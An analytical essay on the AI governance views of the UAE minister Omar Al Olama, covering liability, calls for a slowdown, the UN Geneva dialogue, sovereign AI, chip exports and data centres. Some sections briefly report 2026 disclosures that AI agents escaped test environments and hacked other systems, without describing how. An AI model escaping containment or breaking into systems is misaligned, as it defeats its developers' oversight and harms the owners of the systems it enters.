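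His point about "labs" is a good one, though the companies are less ordinary than he implies. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a non-profit foundation still controls its business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Neither arrangement excuses a company from paying for harm it causes, since that responsibility doesn't depend on a profit motive. A university laboratory whose experiment injured the neighbours would owe them compensation too.

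It is harder to accept that accountability can replace asking how dangerous AI is, because the care the law should demand depends on how much damage a thing can do. A bakery can open after a hygiene inspection, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant needs a licence, years of safety analysis and special insurance. A government cannot know which of these treatments is right for a model's developer until it has decided how dangerous the model is.

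### Escaped agents and the call to slow down

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. That December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

These incidents count against Al Olama's claim that people exaggerate what AI can do. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another system has a serious capability, and its developer has failed to contain it. The disclosures do not show that AI will destroy humanity, so he could still be right on that point. CNBC's question, as Al Bayan renders it, could also refer to outsiders breaking into the companies, so he may not have had the escaped agents in mind.

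As a member of the UAE's cabinet, he also has trouble claiming that AI's capabilities and effects are greatly exaggerated, because the cabinet's 50% target for AI agents would then make little sense. Agents good enough to meet that target are also good enough to do damage when they go wrong.

Some people who share his doubts think the companies have a motive to frighten the public. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suggested that AI leaders had ulterior reasons for their warnings. The same suspicion applies to Huang, because a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. Warnings about future dangers may be good publicity for a powerful product, but it is hard to see how a company facing investigators in Brussels benefits from admitting that an agent hacked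 someone.

The calls to slow down came from inside the industry. In July 2026, workers at leading AI companies asked for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the leaders who said they supported pacing the advance of AI's capabilities (CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call on stage in San Francisco, while Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)).

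It is unclear how sincere the leaders were. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) reported that the bosses there rejected a slowdown, and that Altman, Huang and Benioff preferred self-regulation to legal limits despite the recent incidents. It found that only Amodei was slightly open to a different approach. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* criticises the people who call the technology potentially catastrophic for racing to make it more powerful.

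Al Olama could use this as a reason to ignore them. He could also argue that a slowdown is impractical, since one expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. But he told CNBC that slowing down would be wrong, which is a stronger claim, and a convenient one for a country that is investing heavily in data centres. To defend it, he would have to show that the benefits lost through delay outweigh what developers could learn about controlling their agents in the extra time.

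### What accountability would require in law

If triage software in a Dubai hospital gave a patient too low a priority and she died, her family could sue the hospital. UAE civil law has long required people who harm others to compensate them, and it places extra responsibility on anyone in charge of machinery or of things that need special care. To hold the company that built the underlying model liable, someone would have to prove that the fault lay in the model. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's test records, and the developer's contract with the hospital probably limits what it owes.

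A developer is accountable only if the law gives it a duty to the people its model can hurt and gives those people a way to see the evidence. A court or regulator also needs enough power over the company to make it pay or change the product. Requiring developers to report serious incidents would also help, because outsiders may otherwise never learn of an accident during testing.

The UAE has some of this in law for particular uses. Dubai's 2023 law on autonomous vehicles makes the operator compensate people injured by a driverless car, and lets the operator recover the money from whoever was at fault. This is a good rule, since an injured pedestrian does not have to work out whether the sensor, the software or the maintenance failed. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own courts, data protection rules from 2023 place duties on businesses that use autonomous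 systems to process personal data.

Neither rule covers general-purpose models as such. The AI Office's charter has no penalties. The cabinet's position of October 2024, announced in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (2024), is a policy statement, so an injured person cannot sue under it. His claim that the UAE already has rules establishing accountability is therefore fair for driverless taxis in Dubai but doubtful for the companies he was criticising.

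His complaint that developers escape responsibility also fits awkwardly with use-case regulation, which puts most duties on users such as the hospital. Liability law is probably his best way to keep both ideas, because it can make a developer pay for harm without requiring anyone to license the technology first. The European Union has moved in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. The directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026.

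In *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, Herrera (2026) reports that Benioff told the industry to regulate itself or face lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but much less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and victims who die cannot sue. Catastrophic risks need rules set in advance, with inspections or compulsory insurance.

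For cases that cross borders, Al Olama called in Geneva in July 2026 for an independent judiciary so that institutions like the UN could shape AI's future, The National reported. Such a court could judge only the states and companies that governments agreed to place under it, and the main developers are in the United States and China. At home, the UAE would have to be willing to act against its own business partners, such as OpenAI, in which Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested.

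### Fearing catastrophe while rejecting doom

Within a single week, Al Olama ruled out doom on CNBC and warned of catastrophes from autonomous weapons. The two positions are consistent if doom means AI ending human civilisation and a catastrophe means many people dying in a war or an attack, such as a swarm of drones destroying a city. The policies also differ, because armies can agree on limits for weapons while companies keep developing medical software.

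However, the separation is less clear than he needs it to be. Unlike a missile, an autonomous weapon makes its own choices after launch, so part of the danger is that it will do something its commander did not intend. The agents that escaped from their test environments already had that fault. If an army built weapons on similar software, they could have it too, and a rule about weapons would then depend on how well a civilian company had controlled its model.

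His fear of autonomous weapons therefore fits badly with his statement that people greatly exaggerate AI's capabilities. If AI is much weaker than people think, autonomous weapons will mostly be unreliable, which is a reason for armies to avoid them but a poor reason for an urgent pact between the major powers. He was more persuasive in October 2023, when he warned that AI's power was unprecedented and that governments might act too late. He can hold that view and still think extinction very unlikely, as long as he stops treating the question of how dangerous AI is as a distraction.

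## International rules and access to AI

An agreement on autonomous weapons would need a place where rival powers are willing to talk, and Al Olama thinks the UAE can provide it. He made this case in New Delhi in February 2026, when asked how countries could still cooperate in a polarised world. "The world needs a convener", he answered, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He said that even at the height of the Cold War, governments discussed the danger of nuclear weapons, and countries like Switzerland gave them somewhere to do it.

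Al Olama says a convener should host talks between rivals and amplify the voices of states that nobody represents in the current talks, such as many in Latin America and the Caribbean. He complained that only 20 or 25 countries had taken part in the AI discussions he knew from the G20 and the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023.

The complaint that many countries are left out of writing international AI rules is fair. In 2024 a UN advisory body on which Al Olama sat counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. About 50 countries joined a group supporting the G7's Hiroshima process that year, but the G7 had already written its code of conduct for AI developers.

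The two jobs are hard to combine, though, because rivals speak most freely in small private meetings, while smaller states gain a voice in large open ones. In the 1960s eight non-aligned countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Ethiopia, sat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the text between themselves.

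The UAE has mediated exchanges of thousands of prisoners of war between Russia and Ukraine, although it buys American weapons and trades heavily with Russia. So a host may not need to be neutral about everything, as long as both sides find it useful. On AI, the two sides that matter most are the United States and China.

### From a Dubai roundtable to the UN

The UAE hosted talks on AI governance before most governments took an interest. In February 2018, four months after Al Olama's appointment, the World Government Summit held a Global Governance of AI Roundtable with The Future Society, a non-profit group, and it held another in 2019. Meetings like these produce reports and contacts rather than commitments, but governments had little to commit to in 2018.

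In November 2023, Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UAE signed the summit's declaration, along with 27 other countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. The signatories singled out the risks of highly capable general-purpose models and agreed that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. The declaration was not binding, but by signing it the UAE accepted that the models themselves were a proper subject for international concern. Three weeks earlier, Al Olama had said in Dubai that governments could govern only the uses of AI.

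In February 2024, Sam Altman told Al Olama by video link at the World Governments Summit that the UAE could be a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out new technology under supervision before governments settle the general rules. He said the country could later lead the work on global rules (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*). Altman also wanted to host a one-day conference of experts there on a global system for the most powerful AI. Al Olama replied, "Consider it done; we will do it" (Khaleej Times, 2024, *Dubai*).

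Circuit's *Sam Altman* (2024) adds that Altman and Al Olama had both already recommended an international oversight body for AI. Altman modeled his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A similar body for AI would inspect models and computing sites regardless of their use, so it would be hard for Al Olama to support one while holding that nobody can govern AI.

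He told Bloomberg that he personally wanted the UAE to become a hub for pragmatic regulation and would push for it. Altman was courting investors in the Middle East at the time, according to the interview, which appears on the World Governments Summit website as *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing Ground*. If the UAE now created a sandbox for OpenAI's products, it would be supervising a company that its own MGX fund partly owns.

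At Davos that January, Al Olama said that countries could not regulate AI in silos, in GZERO Media's paraphrase. In September 2024, he spoke at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York, the day before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. He called the compact "a great starting point" and promised the UAE's support, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024). The compact led to the UN's scientific panel on AI and to a dialogue on AI governance open to all 193 member states. The UN had already agreed to hold this dialogue when he complained in New Delhi about talks among 25 countries.

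In October 2024, the UAE's cabinet approved a position on international AI policy that Al Olama's office had drafted with the office of Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister. Its six principles (advancement, cooperation, community, ethics, sustainability and security) are general, but the policies that the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed with them are more specific. The UAE will take part in international forums, support alliances to govern and secure AI, and encourage joint research. It also wants AI tools to have built-in checkpoints through which governments can enforce ethical standards, and it supports international rules that hold countries accountable for developing tools that could cause harm or destabilisation.

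The checkpoints and the accountability rules go beyond use-case regulation. Developers would have to build a checkpoint into every tool, whatever its purpose, and a government could use the checkpoint to enforce censorship as easily as ethics. Rules on what countries develop would also apply to the UAE, since it produces its own models.

### The Geneva speech

On 6 July 2026, Al Olama spoke for the UAE at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026), and ministers had three minutes each to speak. The transcript, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, was generated by speech-recognition software and is not an official record, but his argument in it is clear.

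Al Olama said that people become known as merciful or as tyrants through their decisions, and that because AI agents now make decisions too, people have to shape them to be merciful. He named three protections against tyranny from history. The first was the separation of power, which he explained as access to AI for the many and not just the few. The second was decentralisation, for which he cited the UAE's investments in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America. The third was an independent judiciary, so that bodies such as the UN could guide AI and be "the custodians of where it takes us".

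Press accounts altered the speech. Al Olama spoke of tyrants and tyranny, but The National and other outlets used the word "tyrannical". He mentioned the judiciary, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported as judicial mechanisms that would oversee AI governance across borders. His call to govern AI's effects and his remarks on AI-supported lawmaking appear in the state news agency's version, published in Al Bayan, but not in the transcript. They may come from a prepared text or another meeting, so they are better evidence of the government's position than of what the delegates heard.

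His remedies don't quite match the danger he began with, which was machines that make bad decisions. Wider access would not make an AI agent merciful, and it could put a cruel one in more places. His argument works better if the possible tyrant is whoever controls the AI. That was a common worry in Geneva. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that a handful of companies and countries held most of the computing power, data and talent, and Saudi Arabia's minister said that two countries held 90% of the computing power.

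The UAE's foreign investments reduce this concentration only if they also spread control. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion programme in Kenya, starting with a planned geothermal-powered data centre. It could give Kenyan companies faster and cheaper computing. But if Microsoft and G42 set the prices and decide who may use it, Kenya will still depend on a data centre it doesn't control, even though the centre is closer. Kenya's minister told the Geneva meeting that countries like his risked remaining consumers of technologies they had not shaped.

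### What a court for AI could do

Al Olama did not name a court or say what powers it would have or who could bring a case, perhaps because of the three-minute limit. The idea does not seem to have gained wide support, since a court is not among the main themes that CADE picks out from the co-chairs' summary of the dialogue.

Suppose an AI agent made by an American company shut down a hospital's computers in Nairobi. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Kenya could therefore sue the United States there only with American consent, and the hospital could not sue there at all. An arbitration panel could hear the hospital's claim against the company if governments made companies accept arbitration as a condition of selling AI in their markets. Kenya might struggle to impose that condition alone, but a group of countries would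 have a better chance, and a convener could help bring them together.

Either kind of tribunal would also need law to apply, and no treaty yet defines what a developer owes people in other countries when its system harms them. The UN General Assembly could start without a new court by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on states' existing duties. It did this for climate change at the urging of Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, and the court gave its opinion in 2025. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers can cite it in cases that lead to binding rulings. A similar request on AI would suit a country that wants to speak for smaller states.

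Powerful governments can avoid or disable international courts. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since 2019. In May 2025 the International Court of Justice removed from its list Sudan's claim that the UAE was complicit in genocide, because the UAE had refused the court's jurisdiction over such disputes when it joined the Genocide Convention. The UAE called the claim baseless. The United States and China have made similar reservations to the convention. If Al Olama wants other countries to take his proposed judiciary seriously, he should say whether the UAE would let it hear cases against the UAE.

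### Sovereign AI

Access to AI ranges from a clinic in Guatemala using a chatbot over the internet, to a ministry running a model on its own machines, to a country training a model from scratch. Each step gives more control and costs much more. Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who spoke directly after Al Olama in Geneva, said that access alone was not inclusion and that Latin America and the Caribbean had attracted just 1% of global investment in AI.

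Sovereign AI is a country's ability to run or build AI with computing power, data and models it controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, recommended it to every country in a conversation with Al Olama at the World Governments Summit in February 2024. He said a country's AI "codifies your culture", according to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own account. Al Olama replied that "we completely subscribe to that vision" and that this was why the UAE was creating large language models and mobilising computing power, IT-Online reported.

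Huang was also describing a world in which every government buys the kind of chips Nvidia sells. A later version of the company's account, on the NVIDIA blog, replaces "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country". The new wording leaves out the idea of control, which is the hardest thing to get for a country that depends on imported chips.

### Falcon, Jais and open models

The developers of an open model publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Al Olama has argued for open models only briefly. In New Delhi, he praised India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, for championing open-source systems, which he found reassuring in a world of "haves and have nots".

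The UAE's own releases are a better example of how open models widen access to AI. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B and then the larger Falcon 180B, which was among the most capable open models at the time. In August of that year a G42 company, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the American chipmaker Cerebras released Jais. High-quality Arabic text is scarce online, so the team trained Jais on about 116 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic and more than twice as much English and computer code. A Jordanian ministry, for example, can run Jais on its own servers, adapt it to Jordanian law and keep citizens' data in the country, without needing permission from Abu Dhabi.

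However, once people have downloaded the weights of an openly released model, the developer can't take them back or gradually add limits, so it has to find any serious danger before publication.

These models did not make the UAE self-sufficient either. The Falcon team trained on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, and the Jais team used a supercomputer in California. The UAE also has strong competition as a supplier of open models. The best open models of 2026 are Chinese, and China's industry minister told the Geneva meeting that DeepSeek and other Chinese open models had greatly lowered the cost of adopting AI.

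### Chips from Washington

In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to the UAE, partly because officials feared that China could gain access to them there. The Biden administration proposed limits on chip exports to most countries in January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew that plan in May, just before the president visited Abu Dhabi.

During the visit, on 15 May, the two governments launched a joint AI cluster at the presidential palace (The National, 2025). The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would have a capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. One part is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Al Olama said in January 2026 that Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026). A month later, on the panel in New Delhi, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan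 called the 2025 partnership a template for many more.

Advanced American chips arrived in May 2026, a year after the ceremony, and the campus's first 500 megawatts were due to start up that year, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* (2026). The UAE supplies the land, the power and much of the money, but the US government can still refuse the next shipment of chips, so the UAE's AI is only partly sovereign. That may be as much sovereignty as a country its size can achieve, since even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan to make its best chips.

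### Data centres in wartime

Early in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Egypt Independent (2026). Salesforce's Marc Benioff raised the subject with Al Olama at Dreamforce on 15 September. The company had kept its backup and recovery systems at two sites in the UAE, both through Amazon, and Benioff said it lost both on the first day of the war. Salesforce recovered what it could and opened another backup centre outside the country. That week, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its UAE zones, Stan reports.

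Al Olama told Benioff that data centres were "more important than bridges", roads or tunnels, because people's whole lives were on their devices. He said the UAE would change its requirements for the centres and stop promoting their locations. The state news agency's account of the conversation, which Al Bayan published, leaves out the destroyed centres.

Keeping a data centre's location secret is sensible but has limits, because satellites can see a five-gigawatt campus. Nagraj (2026) reports in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* that Oracle is also wary of publishing the locations of its new centres in the Gulf, and that it offers "digital embassies". A digital embassy is a data centre abroad in which a country's own law protects its data; Estonia has kept one in Luxembourg for years. This complicates the idea of sovereign AI, since a country's data may be safest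 in another country.

The strikes also gave Al Olama another reason to favour decentralisation, because many small sites would be harder for an enemy to destroy than one large one. But the UAE has continued to centralise. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that state-backed companies kept building the Abu Dhabi campus through the war after taking steps to protect their workers.

### The UAE as a neutral host

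The UAE depends on the United States for the AI it hopes to build its economy on, whereas Switzerland did not depend on either superpower for a missile programme while it hosted their talks. Emirati diplomats present this dependence as a choice of partner. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, has written that the country left OPEC, the oil exporters' group, because the era of oil was over, and that the new club is one of AI, advanced technology and trusted partnerships. The UAE has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether the UAE, as host, would press Washington on anything.

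Americans used to have the opposite worry, that the UAE was too close to China. In January 2024 members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links to Huawei and other Chinese companies. G42 denied the allegations. It had already said it was removing Chinese equipment, and its investment fund sold its stakes in Chinese companies. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security terms that the US and UAE governments backed. These steps answered the American objection, but they also left the UAE less balanced between the United States and China, and so less useful as a host.

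The UAE also has competitors. At the same session in Geneva, Qatar's minister announced a global AI coalition, Saudi Arabia's minister offered his country as the UN's "partner of choice", and Switzerland's minister invited everyone to Geneva for the next global AI summit in June 2027. The UAE's advantages over Switzerland are its money, data centres and willingness to move fast. These matter more for hosting a trade fair than for hosting a negotiation in which the host should have little at stake.

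The UAE's treatment of critics is a further problem, because talks on AI governance need people who will say when a government is misusing AI. In 2016 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with the Israeli spyware Pegasus. They thought the operator was probably the UAE government. A court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison in 2018 over his posts online, and another added 15 years in 2024 after a mass trial. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the UAE used the popular messaging app ToTok to spy on its users.

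The government disputes this account. It said later reports that it had used Pegasus against journalists and others were categorically false. ToTok's founders denied spying, and the telecoms regulator said UAE law forbids unlawful interception. Officials said the defendants in the mass trial had supported terrorism and had received a fair hearing, which UN human rights experts disputed.

The UN's 2023 climate conference in Dubai offers a partial solution. The UN ran the negotiating area under its own rules, and campaigners were able to hold a small protest there for Mansoor. A similar arrangement would let foreign critics speak at an AI summit in Dubai, but an Emirati who joined them would still be subject to UAE law after the summit.
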